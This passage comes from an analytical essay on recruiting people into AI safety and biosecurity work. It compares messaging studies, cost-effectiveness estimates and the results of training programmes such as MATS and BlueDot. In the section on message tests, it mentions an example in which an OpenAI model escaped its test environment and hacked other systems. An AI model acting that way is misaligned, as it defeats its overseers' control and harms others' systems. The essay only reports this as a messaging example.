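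His main reason was that recruiters should promote goals and not means. Someone who persuades people to eat less meat for their health may find that they swap beef for chicken. Likewise, people who join a movement to stop one danger may not do what its founders would have wanted when circumstances change. MacAskill described three ways this could happen:

- Recruits might neglect other threats to a good future. Engineers could make AI obey its owners, for example, and the owners could then use it to fix bad values in place permanently.
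- Some listeners might accept that AI will be enormously powerful, decide that the benefits to themselves outweigh a small risk, and try to build it faster.
- AI progress might slow down. Recruits who came because of an emergency would then drift away, and the people who had announced the emergency would lose credibility.

The slowdown has not happened. The other two worries remain, and the one about acceleration is a particular problem for Alexander's approach, because an appeal to a listener's own lifespan applies to the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Nanda had conceded something close to MacAskill's general point. He wrote that if early effective altruists had reduced their pitch to fighting global poverty, the movement might never have taken up existential risk, and that a movement built on his own pitch might miss the next neglected cause. He accepted that tradeoff for introductory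 material, and wanted the later stages to teach people to compare causes for themselves.

One commenter replied to MacAskill that people have to accept the arguments about AI before they can work usefully on AI risk. Longtermism doesn't make those arguments easier to accept, so teaching it first only adds a step. This seems right if the aim is to fill jobs in AI safety. But MacAskill wanted people who would still be useful if those jobs stopped being the priority, and for that purpose the extra step may be worthwhile even though some people drop out.

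### Counting only the people alive now

Zabel, Nanda and Alexander all rely on the idea that existential risk deserves priority even for someone who ignores future generations. A simple formula tests this:

Cost per expected life saved = cost ÷ (reduction in probability × people alive)

A hypothetical project that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, at $1,250 each. That figure is an average, because the project would almost certainly save nobody but has a small chance of saving everyone.

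GiveWell's grants are the obvious comparison. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, the average cost per life saved ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets, according to figures GiveWell updated in November 2025. The invented project looks about three or four times better than these grants, but two or three times worse if it is ten times less effective than its backers believe.

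| Reduction in extinction risk for $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0028 percentage points | About 222,000 | $4,500 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |

In the middle row, the two kinds of giving are about equally cost-effective. A donor who counts only living people should prefer the project if $1 billion buys more than about a one-in-36,000 reduction in the risk of extinction. Nobody can measure a reduction of that size. GiveWell's estimates are uncertain too, but over a much narrower range. For two grants it made in March 2024 for the same malaria medicine, it estimated a cost of about $3,500 per life saved in one part of Nigeria and $6,500 in Togo.

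Very large sums, such as Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment to GiveWell, also complicate the comparison. GiveWell expects the cost of saving a life to rise when its funding grows quickly, because it funds the best opportunities first. Spending on existential risk has the same problem. A commenter on Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) guessed that the first billion dollars spent on these risks would do ten to a hundred times as much good per dollar as money added after tens of billions had been spent.

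Lifland was suspicious that people with opposite views about future generations should all arrive at the same career, so he tested the claim that concern for the future was unnecessary. For AI, he started from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1 per cent. He assumed thirty years of this spending, or $3 billion, and used Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk this century. A 1 per cent cut in that risk is 0.1 percentage points, which, counting only people alive today, saves 8 million expected lives at $375 each. On the same basis, he estimated about $1,000 per life for biosecurity and $1,250 for preventing nuclear war. His figure for animal welfare was $450 for the equivalent of a human life, and for GiveWell's charities it was $4,500, their estimated cost at the time.

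Lifland called the options roughly equal, even though these figures seem to favour existential risk, because he thought many of them could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. For biosecurity, for example, the paper he used implied about $104,000 per life and called that estimate conservative. Lifland chose an optimistic value a hundred times lower, partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. Without that choice, biosecurity would look far worse than malaria nets. He also listed a general figure of $125 to $1,250 for reducing existential risk. A commenter pointed out that this figure came from what a proposed fund would be willing to pay, which doesn't show that any projects were available at that price.

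Several of the people closest to the funding were unconvinced by the case based only on people alive today. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than the 80,000 Hours estimate implied. Moskovitz remarked that being only 4 to 20 times better, without counting future people, was not a decisive argument.

Other adjustments both weaken and strengthen the case for prevention. If the danger is spread over a century, many people alive today will die of something else first, which lowers the value of prevention to them. Most children saved by malaria nets also have more years ahead of them than the average person alive. But a vaccine programme aimed at the worst pandemic will also save lives in ordinary ones. Animal welfare may be the strongest competing cause, because its estimated value depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts,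 and some commenters put it far above Lifland's figure.

The premise behind the newer pitch is partly right. A person who cares only about the living has good reason to take existential risk seriously. Whether it deserves money ahead of malaria or factory farming depends on guesses about how much risk a dollar removes. If those guesses are too optimistic, the case for funding it depends on concern for future people. Alexander replied to Lifland that his own motivation lay somewhere in between. He thought extinction would be worse than the deaths alone and doubted that most people needed a fuller theory than that. This view is reasonable, but it already gives some weight to there being a future.

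### What a government can justify

Governments spend far more than GiveWell to save a life, so they need much less persuading to fund catastrophe prevention. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend heavily on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to roads and pollution. An agency estimates what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, then scales that amount up to get a price for saving one life on average.

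Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates they derive a 17 per cent chance of one in the next hundred years, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such an event within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They then consider a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points:

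1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe would give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. The package therefore cuts each person's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

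Americans alive today would gain about 80 per cent of the years of life saved, and their share alone is worth about $517 billion. The authors think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and that would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest step in the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many versions of the world that fit current evidence, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but it is still a judgement. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The case is strongest for biosecurity, which accounts for around $300 billion of the $320 billion of spending they itemise. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making another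 disaster on the scale of COVID-19 less likely, and there is some historical evidence of how often those happen.

A result that satisfies a finance ministry may not satisfy a donor. The package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. If preventing a catastrophe saves at least 5 billion people worldwide, the cost per life is up to $80,000 on the cautious estimate and up to $16,000 on the preferred one. Even $16,000 is about three to five times what GiveWell pays to save a life, though the best measures in the package must cost less per life than the average. Lifland raised this objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument, saying that altruists should compare a project with the best opportunities anywhere, not with the American government's threshold.

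Shulman and Thornley also say that longtermists should not ask governments to act on their strongest argument. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice today is worthwhile for a tiny reduction in that risk. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley expect policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to remove nearly as much existential risk, and voters could accept those policies.

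They leave longtermism a smaller role. Some projects, such as refuges whose residents would rebuild civilisation after a disaster, do little for people alive today but could matter a great deal later. They argue that governments should fund these projects as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future, and that longtermists can try to increase that willingness. Lifland's commenters noticed the same difference within biosecurity. A pandemic that kills 99 per cent of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everybody if only people alive today count, but a longtermist may care most about saving the last 1 per cent, because the survivors could recover. People who have heard only that a pandemic might kill them therefore have little reason to spend their careers on refuges.

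### What one person can justify

Unlike a government, a student choosing a career does not act for hundreds of millions of people. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 per cent, and a field of 10,000 equally useful people can reduce it to 9 per cent. Each of them then lowers the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million.

This career is an excellent choice for an altruist because it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, but it barely improves Nadia's own safety. It lowers her risk of dying by one in a million, which is about the average American's risk of dying in traffic over three days. At the Department of Transportation's figures of $7 million to $16.5 million per life, that reduction is worth between $7 and $17 to her. Including her family and friends brings the total to a few hundred dollars.

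Alexander's pitch can therefore convince her that the problem is real, but fear for her own life gives her almost no reason to work on it herself. She could let the other 9,999 do it. Lifland thought that people who cared only about themselves or their families would do better to enjoy the time they had. She needs another motive, such as altruism, a sense of duty, or interest in the work. Zabel's version of the message allows for this, since she wanted to tell people both that the danger threatened them and that preventing it was good and noble. In practice, the other motive may not need to be strong. AI safety jobs pay salaries, and a student who already likes machine learning may need only a slight preference for this problem over another.

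Nanda wrote that he found it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and the people around him than from tail risks, and that spending time with effective altruists made AI safety feel urgent and high-status. He didn't need longtermist philosophy, but he did benefit from the general movement. This is one person's experience, but a field that recruits without EA will probably have to provide a similar community itself.

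Lifland thought honesty mattered most with people who might give their careers to the problem. A recruiter who chose AI over malaria partly for the sake of future generations misleads a student by saying that the short-term case settles the matter. Lifland suggested raising the risks before using the word "longtermism", explaining that many of them could come soon, and then saying plainly that humanity's potentially long future is part of the reason to put them first. Many people already worry about climate change on behalf of those not yet born, so it offers a familiar comparison. Raising the risks first keeps most of the simplicity that Nanda and Alexander wanted, and the student still learns the recruiter's real reasons before she commits.

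### Tests of the wording

MacAskill thought it was very hard to predict without testing which ideas would appeal to people, since even "future generations" and "the unborn" can provoke opposite reactions. He cited tests by Rethink Priorities, which he took to show that the educated public liked longtermism and existential risk about equally. But two of the three most popular messages he quoted were mainly about preparing for disasters, and only one was mainly about descendants, so they were weak evidence for leading with longtermism.

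In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies that compared the labels more directly. In all three, people rated ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal", and Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to match the national population.

In the first study, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes. For each cause, they were randomly assigned a moderate version or a more controversial one. The controversial version for AI mentioned human extinction, while the moderate one mentioned research and regulation to keep AI safe. Controversial versions were generally less popular, but how much less varied greatly between causes. People liked pandemic preparedness just as much when the description mentioned the destruction of humanity, perhaps because COVID-19 had made such warnings sound less alarmist.

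The second study divided about 2,100 Americans into three groups of roughly 700, which rated names alone, descriptions alone, or both together. Longtermism did badly in every group. When asked which items they liked most and least, people chose longtermism least often as their favourite and most often as their least favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well as a name and as a description. Many of the other names did poorly on their own because people stayed neutral about terms they didn't understand. An explanation helped those names but not longtermism.

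In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated both broad ideas and particular causes, each shown with its name and a description. The last column below shows an estimate of how often a person would rate AI safety above the other item, so 50 per cent would mean no difference.

| Item | Mean rating out of 7 | Chance of rating AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
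| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Effective altruism scored close to effective giving, and pandemic preparedness was in the top group with AI safety. People most wanted to learn more about global catastrophic risk and AI safety. They were much less interested in learning about pandemics, and longtermism again came last.

These results support Zabel's doubts about longtermism as an opening message. They give much less support to choosing a single field over a broad label, because global catastrophic risk did as well as AI safety. On average, people were mildly favourable to longtermism, rating it above the midpoint of the scale. It did somewhat better among younger people, the usual targets of recruitment, but still worse than the alternatives.

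The wording may explain part of the gap. The American study described longtermism as concern for a future potentially "hundreds or thousands of years away", but illustrated catastrophic risk with concrete examples such as pandemics and nuclear war. A description of longtermism that mentioned grandchildren might have done better. Rethink Priorities advised against relying heavily on pilots of this size before testing more wordings. It also set up prediction markets on six of the comparisons. Traders got four wrong, mostly because they expected people to prefer EA or effective giving over work on catastrophes. MacAskill was right that guesses about messages are unreliable, though his own guess in favour of longtermism also looks mistaken.

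More recent tests of AI messages give some reason to doubt the advice to start with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily connect human extinction with their own lives. Alexander found the personal threat of extinction compelling, but if this explanation is right, most people may feel more personally threatened by losing a job.

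Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that summer, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The case for safety rules that worked with all four groups began with present problems that listeners already recognised, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then moved to emerging problems, using the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then to future catastrophes.

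Both tests looked at how to win public support, and the best message for that may attract the wrong recruits. A student who joins because AI threatens jobs may sensibly decide to study employment. An organiser who wants researchers to try to stop an AI system from escaping human control has to mention that danger fairly soon, even if most people would rather hear about something else.

### Liking a message and changing a career

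People's reported views on AI are easy to change for a short time. In a pilot that one organiser describes in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 21 per cent much more. Support for federal regulation rose among 80 per cent. People who have just read a warning may well say that it affected them, and they can state a stronger opinion about regulation without having to act on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a related design, asking the audience before and after a Harvard book talk how large the risk was, how confident they were in that estimate and how much priority the risk deserved. Such answers can show whether an argument persuades people who chose to hear it, but not whether any of them will look for a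 different job.

Average ratings are also a poor guide to recruitment because AI safety needs a few thousand people who will retrain, whereas a campaign for new laws needs mild approval from millions. Suppose 1,000 students see one message; 700 like it, and two change their plans. Another 1,000 see a second message; 300 like it, and ten change their plans. The second message is less popular but brings in five times as many people. Philosophical arguments about the far future might work this way, putting off most listeners but strongly motivating a few. That would fit Zabel's observation that EA had produced so many of the people she knew in the field, and a survey of average approval could not rule it out.

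Another limit of Rethink Priorities' pilots is that most participants rated several ideas side by side, while a student at a freshers' fair sees one stall at a time and may never compare its name with another. In later studies, the organisation planned to show each person one realistic advertisement and measure something closer to action, such as interest in joining a mailing list. An organiser could go further by randomly assigning different invitations to similar students, then counting how many apply, how many finish the course and how many are working on the problem two years later.

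## How each pipeline turns newcomers into workers

Organisers call the path from first contact with an idea to a job working on it a pipeline. The general movement, AI safety and biosecurity each have one, though the three share many people and much of their funding. Recruiters publish how many people enter each stage, and sometimes what a stage costs or where its graduates now work, but they have rarely randomised their invitations or followed everyone for two years.

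### From an introductory course to EA Global

A newcomer to the general movement typically takes an introductory course, joins a local group, attends a regional conference and then EA Global, and looks for a job along the way. CEA tracks this by sorting the people who use its programmes into levels.

| Level | Typical activity | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Attends an online event or reads several pages of the website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
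| Engaging repeatedly | Finishes an introductory course or goes to a regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to act | Attends EA Global or becomes highly engaged in a university group | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Contributing | Holds a job that CEA counts as high-impact | About 2,250 | About 2,700 |

This growth of 20 to 25 per cent beat CEA's target of 7.5 to 10 per cent and followed two years of moderate decline.

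This table doesn't show conversion rates, because CEA doesn't follow one year's newcomers from level to level. About half as many people start to act (4,900) as engage repeatedly (10,000), partly because CEA counts anyone at a higher level in the lower ones too. Some of the 4,900 first came to EA ten years ago.

The first three levels measure engagement. CEA puts everyone who attends EA Global in the third because the conference selects its attendees, but it accepts that some of them aren't committed and that some committed people skip a year. The fourth level counts jobs, but it leaves out donors and doesn't show whether CEA's programmes led to the jobs. Its growth rate is also partly an estimate, because a supplier's data stopped in November. An evaluator who had just joined CEA named career changes and donations as a top priority, but had no results yet.

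A pilot programme for university groups had some of the fastest growth. Graduates of its introductory courses rose from 113 to 235, and highly engaged members from 36 to 84. CEA's larger and cheaper support programme grew more slowly, from about 650 to 700 graduates and from about 200 to 275 highly engaged members. Both programmes now have a little over one highly engaged member for every three people who graduate in a year.

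CEA spent $20.5 million in 2025, excluding EA Funds and an office building it took over. That is about $4,200 for each person at the third level or above, although the money also paid for services such as the EA Forum.

### From a first course to an AI safety job

The AI safety pipeline has more separate organisations, and each tends to specialise in one stage. Beginners often start with BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups in Cambridge. Its courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it taught 400 people in its first AI safety course in 2022 and 3,500 people in 2024, and has now taught more than 10,000 in total. It has raised $71 million and given out $12.6 million in grants, some of them to people changing careers. Introductory teaching is comparatively cheap, at about £440 per student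 for the 2022 course.

A university group can teach the same material in person. Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024, funds and mentors many of these groups through a programme that has grown from 15 student organisers a semester to over 100.

Kairos also runs SPAR, a part-time, remote program in which beginners spend three months on a research project under an experienced mentor. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. For a later round, Kairos (2026) received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one in twelve. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones rose too.

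The next stage is a full-time fellowship, and MATS is among the best known. Its fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley, London or remotely, meeting regularly with a mentor and a research manager. About three-quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months with full funding, according to MATS (2026). Each fellow currently gets a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, housing and food. For summer 2026, 2,210 people completed applications and about 120 received offers, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts* (2026). Two years earlier the programme had half as many applicants.

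People who want to work in policy can apply to fellowships such as those at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. In 2025, alumni of GovAI's programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

The last step, from fellowship to job, has become crowded. Kairos and Constellation expected more than 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. One year's fellows would equal at least half the field's current full-time staff. Some people do several fellowships, and others return to their degrees, but the field cannot hire at this rate without growing extremely fast.

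Hiring managers still complain of shortages. After 23 interviews across the field, MATS concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, so they hire only juniors who need little supervision. Kairos and Constellation think generalists, who run programmes and organisations, have become scarcer than researchers. Many people apply for such work, and MATS hires only about 2 per cent of applicants for its operations jobs. The field lacks people with both experience and a good knowledge of AI safety, and an introductory course cannot provide much of either.

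### Biosecurity borrows from AI safety

Biosecurity recruiters have to work within existing professions. Governments, hospitals and universities employ virologists, epidemiologists and public-health officials, who have their own degrees, journals and career ladders. A bright computer science student can do publishable AI safety work after a few months of training, while a bright biology student may need a doctorate before she can lead a laboratory project. A government job may also require citizenship or a security clearance.

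AI safety depends less on credentials than biosecurity does. Of the 72 MATS alumni who answered a survey in 2024, 40 per cent had no degree above a bachelor's and only 20 per cent had a doctorate. SPAR requires the biosecurity mentors who supervise its projects to have roughly the experience of someone late in a PhD. It requires similar experience of AI safety mentors, but having done MATS is enough.

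Dangerous information creates a second difficulty. A newcomer who worked out how to make a virus spread more easily could cause harm by publishing the method. Course organisers therefore have to consider which threats to describe in detail, and they may prefer to teach defences such as early detection, ventilation and protective equipment. Biosecurity students also find it harder to prove their ability, because they may have to show their best work privately, to people who already trust them. In AI safety, recruits often prove their ability in public. Of the alumni who answered MATS's survey, 45 per cent had published a post about their research on the discussion site LessWrong.

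Until recently, longtermists entering biosecurity had few programmes to choose from. Several now exist, most of them run by AI safety organisations. BlueDot added a biosecurity course in 2023 and employs someone to find and support promising people in the field. SPAR first accepted biosecurity projects in spring 2026. MATS has a biosecurity track for technical researchers working on the overlap between advanced AI and catastrophic biological risk. Kairos has taken over a workshop series covering both fields and plans others specifically for biosecurity.

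AI safety and biosecurity training are funded through the same organisations. BlueDot's $12.6 million in grants covers both fields, as does the $50 million that Kairos has raised for the next two years, and SPAR's biosecurity projects can apply for up to $30,000 each. This gives biosecurity trainees more support than they had in 2022, but makes their pipeline dependent on AI safety. Programmes that exist mainly to make AI go well will favour work that overlaps with biosecurity, such as preventing AI systems from helping to design biological weapons. They have less reason to train someone who wants to improve hospital ventilation. A general longtermist group can recruit that person, but she will then need a public-health degree or an engineering job, which no movement provides.

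### Placements and what caused them

These are the headline figures for the main organisations:

| Organisation | Size | Money | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 4,900 people starting to act or further along (2025) | $21.8 million spent in 2025 | About 2,700 people in high-impact jobs |
| BlueDot Impact | Over 10,000 trained | $71 million raised | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
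| Kairos | Over 500 places in the latest SPAR round | $50 million for two years | About 80 people in full-time AI safety jobs |
| MATS | About 120 offers for summer 2026 | $43,200 per fellow, plus housing and food | 75% of alumni from before 2026 in the field |

Kairos can now spend about $25 million a year, more than CEA does, although it had only three staff in January 2026.

The results are much harder to compare than the budgets, because each organisation counts something different. CEA includes jobs in any cause. Kairos counts only people at organisations it considers committed to AI safety, which it found with an automated search and then checked by hand. BlueDot Impact doesn't define an impactful role. If its 25 per cent applied to everyone it has trained, about 2,500 people would have such roles, which is within Kidd's range for the entire field. BlueDot must therefore be using the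 term broadly, or the percentage must describe a smaller group. MATS has trained over 500 people, so its 75 per cent implies about 375 workers, or between a tenth and a fifth of the field.

None of these figures shows how many people would have found the same work without help. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 AI safety programmes publish about their results. None reported a comparison group, though all reject many applicants and keep those applicants' scores and contact details. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published its full cost per outcome. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on their participants' opinions.

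Suppose Nadia completes a fellowship and gets a research job. The field gains a worker only if she would not have got such a job without the fellowship and her employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people that keen are the most likely to have entered the field on their own, so a high placement rate may mostly reflect careful selection.

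MATS's own evidence doesn't show how much the programme adds to the field's output. In a 2025 survey of its alumni, 32 credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with useful contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills make the field more productive, but a stronger CV may only put one applicant ahead of another. It does save employers some of the work of finding good people.

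Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get strong researchers into the field faster, and doesn't expect to be the only reason they enter. Its mentors are volunteers who want the best applicants, so choosing fellows by lottery could drive mentors away. He also said Coefficient Giving had studied MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results.

Thomas-Walters proposed a cheaper test that needs no lottery. Researchers would use public information to compare the jobs held eighteen months later by people who just got in and people who just missed. Someone who works with the training programme ML4Good objected that most of a programme's value may come from its top three participants, whom this method would never study. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has the data to settle this, but funders could at least use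 the comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, and it would take none of the mentors' time.

### Five times the applicants at MIT

In the best-known direct comparison of the two kinds of group, Jeyapragasan reported in 2023 that AI safety programmes at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students who had won or done very well in international competitions, or had significant research experience, took part in AI safety activities, but very few of them took part in EA ones. He thought the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with somewhat smaller ratios. Graduate students and professors were also more interested in the AI safety groups.

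Jeyapragasan, who had helped to run the MIT group, called his evidence anecdotal. The AI safety groups were too new for him to know whether early enthusiasm would last, while EA groups had a longer record. MIT is also an unusually good place to recruit for a technical subject, and he was recruiting in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The two programmes also ran side by side. A student who cared about AI might have joined the EA group if it had been the only one, so the ratio partly measures how existing interest divided between them.

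Later in 2023 he gave the general movement more credit. He was surprised by how many of the people most involved in the AI safety group had come from EA or joined EA afterwards, and he thought EA was unusually good at getting people to act on their beliefs.

In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill (2023) defended the general groups that his team at CEA supported. He welcomed AI safety groups and agreed that talking directly about AI was the most straightforward way to get people to work on it. But, like Robinson, he thought focusing on a single cause would miss talented people whom EA's broader question attracts. He also cited Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which 42 per cent of respondents mentioned local groups.

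Jeyapragasan counted people entering the pipeline, while Gledhill cited people who had already come through it. Five applications in 2023 could lead to no workers, and a group that was successful in 2016 might attract few students today.

### What the funder's surveys can show

Open Philanthropy surveyed people at the end of the pipeline in 2020 and 2023. Both times, it asked them in an open-ended question to name the four influences that had mattered most. In 2020 they gave 867 answers, and slightly under half clearly related to EA or similar communities. The rest included answers such as a supportive family or an altruistic nature.

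Of the respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 61 per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. 44 per cent had earned their first degree at one, compared with about 15 per cent in the previous year's much larger EA Survey. The high share from top universities helps explain why university groups received 65 to 75 per cent of the credit given to all groups. A survey that invited more people from ordinary universities or in mid-career might have given city groups a larger share.

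Asya Bergal of the funder's capacity-building team published results from the second survey. Of 329 respondents in 2023, 25 per cent named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, 12 per cent named EA Global or its regional conferences, and 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing. Six people named MATS and five named BlueDot's online AI safety course, about 2 per cent each.

The general pipeline's lead may be less decisive than it looks, because recent programmes had little chance of doing well. The AI safety course began in 2021, and the first MATS cohort ran that winter. The 2020 invitations went mostly to people the funder already knew. If the same was true in 2023, and a recruit needs three years to become known, the second survey mostly measured recruitment up to 2020, before either programme existed.

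The comparison also depends on the size of each programme. MATS had only about 160 alumni from its first four cohorts, judging by the response rate to its 2024 survey, so it is quite impressive that six of 329 respondents named it. University groups had been recruiting for years at many universities, so they should appear more often even if each member was less likely to become a researcher. The "university group" category may also include some AI safety groups, which makes the 25 per cent an uncertain measure of EA's contribution.

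The funder also had an interest in the results. Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding, and she used the survey to argue that more people should work on recruitment. The foundation could identify respondents to the 2020 survey, and some of them may have hoped for its money. The surveys are good evidence that courses, groups and conferences can change careers, but they can't be used to rank an old programme against a new one.

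Bergal's stories of individual careers suggest that the two pipelines overlap. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He trained in machine learning, did MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Another researcher joined Harvard's AI safety reading group, met a future mentor at its retreat and went from MATS to a job at Redwood Research. A third person, whose career could be credited to either strategy, found 80,000 Hours online, joined Oxford's EA group and argued with friends there about AI, then took two fellowships before becoming a grantmaker.

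### What each applicant is worth

A larger number of applicants helps only if enough of them go on to do useful work. A simple formula makes this explicit:

Yield = applicants × share who take up the work × share who stay × value of each person's work

The following numbers are invented, except for the fivefold difference in applicants at MIT.

| | General group | AI safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 500 |
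| Share who take up AI safety work | 10% | 4% |
| Share of those who stay | 60% | 50% |
| Value of each person's work | 1 | 0.8 |
| Yield | 6 | 8 |

The AI safety group does worse at every stage after the application but still produces more workers, because it has five times as many applicants. Its three later rates multiply to 0.016, about 27 per cent of the general group's 0.06. It would produce fewer workers only if that percentage fell below 20. If only 3 per cent of its applicants took up the work, the two groups would tie.

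This fivefold advantage could disappear over the three later stages. If the AI safety group did half as well as the general group at each one, its rate across all three would be an eighth of the general group's, and five times an eighth is less than one. Jeyapragasan wondered whether strong ethical commitments mattered more for lasting career changes than he had assumed. In a comment on Gledhill's essay, the organiser Milena Canzler suggested that they might, because a community with similar values helps people stick to high-impact careers when their workplaces reward other things. But nobody has compared how long recruits from the two kinds of group stay in AI safety.

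The formula also leaves out what people would have done otherwise. If half of the 8 people the AI safety group yields would have entered the field anyway, the group adds only 4. The general group also adds 4 if a third of its 6 would have done so. AI safety applicants are more likely to know about the subject already, increasingly so as AI has filled the news. Kairos disputes that most of the 80 people it placed would have entered the field anyway, because many of them had used no other AI safety programme.

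The rates also depend on the number of applicants. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, and another thousand applications would not have created more mentors. They might have improved the quality of those chosen, but most of the extra applicants would have been rejected. When supervision or jobs are scarce, a pipeline that attracts five times as many newcomers as another will produce much less than five times as many workers.

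Anyone who values other causes would also count the general group's members who go into those causes. If three of them go into animal welfare or global health and each does as much good as an AI safety researcher, the group's yield rises from 6 to 9 and overtakes that of the field-specific group. Jeyapragasan assumed that reducing existential risk from AI was probably the most effective way to do good, so work on other causes is worth less in his calculation. The choice between groups therefore depends partly on how valuable one thinks each cause is, which can't be determined by counting applicants.

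### Recruits who make AI more powerful

A recruit's work can also do more harm than good. A student who learns machine learning to make AI safe may end up making it more capable, which people in the field have feared for years. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (Kidd, 2023) covers both this fear and a related one, that programmes train more researchers than there are jobs. The two are linked, because people who can't find safety jobs have skills that AI companies will pay for.

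In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent of respondents were working on AI alignment or control, or researching alignment independently. Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4 per cent) was working on capabilities. The true share may be higher, because only 46 per cent of alumni had answered, and those building more powerful models had less reason than most to reply. MATS later listed three alumni working on capabilities, including two who had answered too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked on training new models at Anthropic, and one of these described the job as covering both alignment and pretraining, so the categories can overlap.

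Less selective programmes may lose more of their graduates to capabilities work, since those graduates find it harder to get safety jobs. In the discussion of Jeyapragasan's essay, one participant made a rough guess that university groups produce one capabilities researcher for every 10 to 50 safety researchers. Others thought this too optimistic, and some knew people who had taken capabilities jobs after going through such groups.

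Jeyapragasan thought that field-building might still be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. He reasoned that the industry was already so large that one more person would barely speed it up, while a safety researcher joined a small field. On this view, a capabilities researcher does less than a tenth as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Someone who thinks the two effects are equal would want at least as many safety researchers as capabilities researchers. Nobody can measure either effect, but on Jeyapragasan's assumptions, MATS would do harm only if it produced far more capabilities researchers per safety researcher than its figures suggest.

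He also conceded that writing and recruitment by people worried about AI had helped speed up its development, perhaps more than they had improved safety. MacAskill had a similar worry. Better selection cannot fully remove this risk, and general groups also run some of it when they teach students about AI.

### Two groups on one campus

Good student organisers are scarce, and Gledhill feared that if all the best ones chose one kind of group, the other would become irrelevant or shut down. He also thought some people were naturally better suited to one than the other. An organiser who loves machine learning may find moral philosophy boring, and someone with no technical background can lead an excellent EA course.

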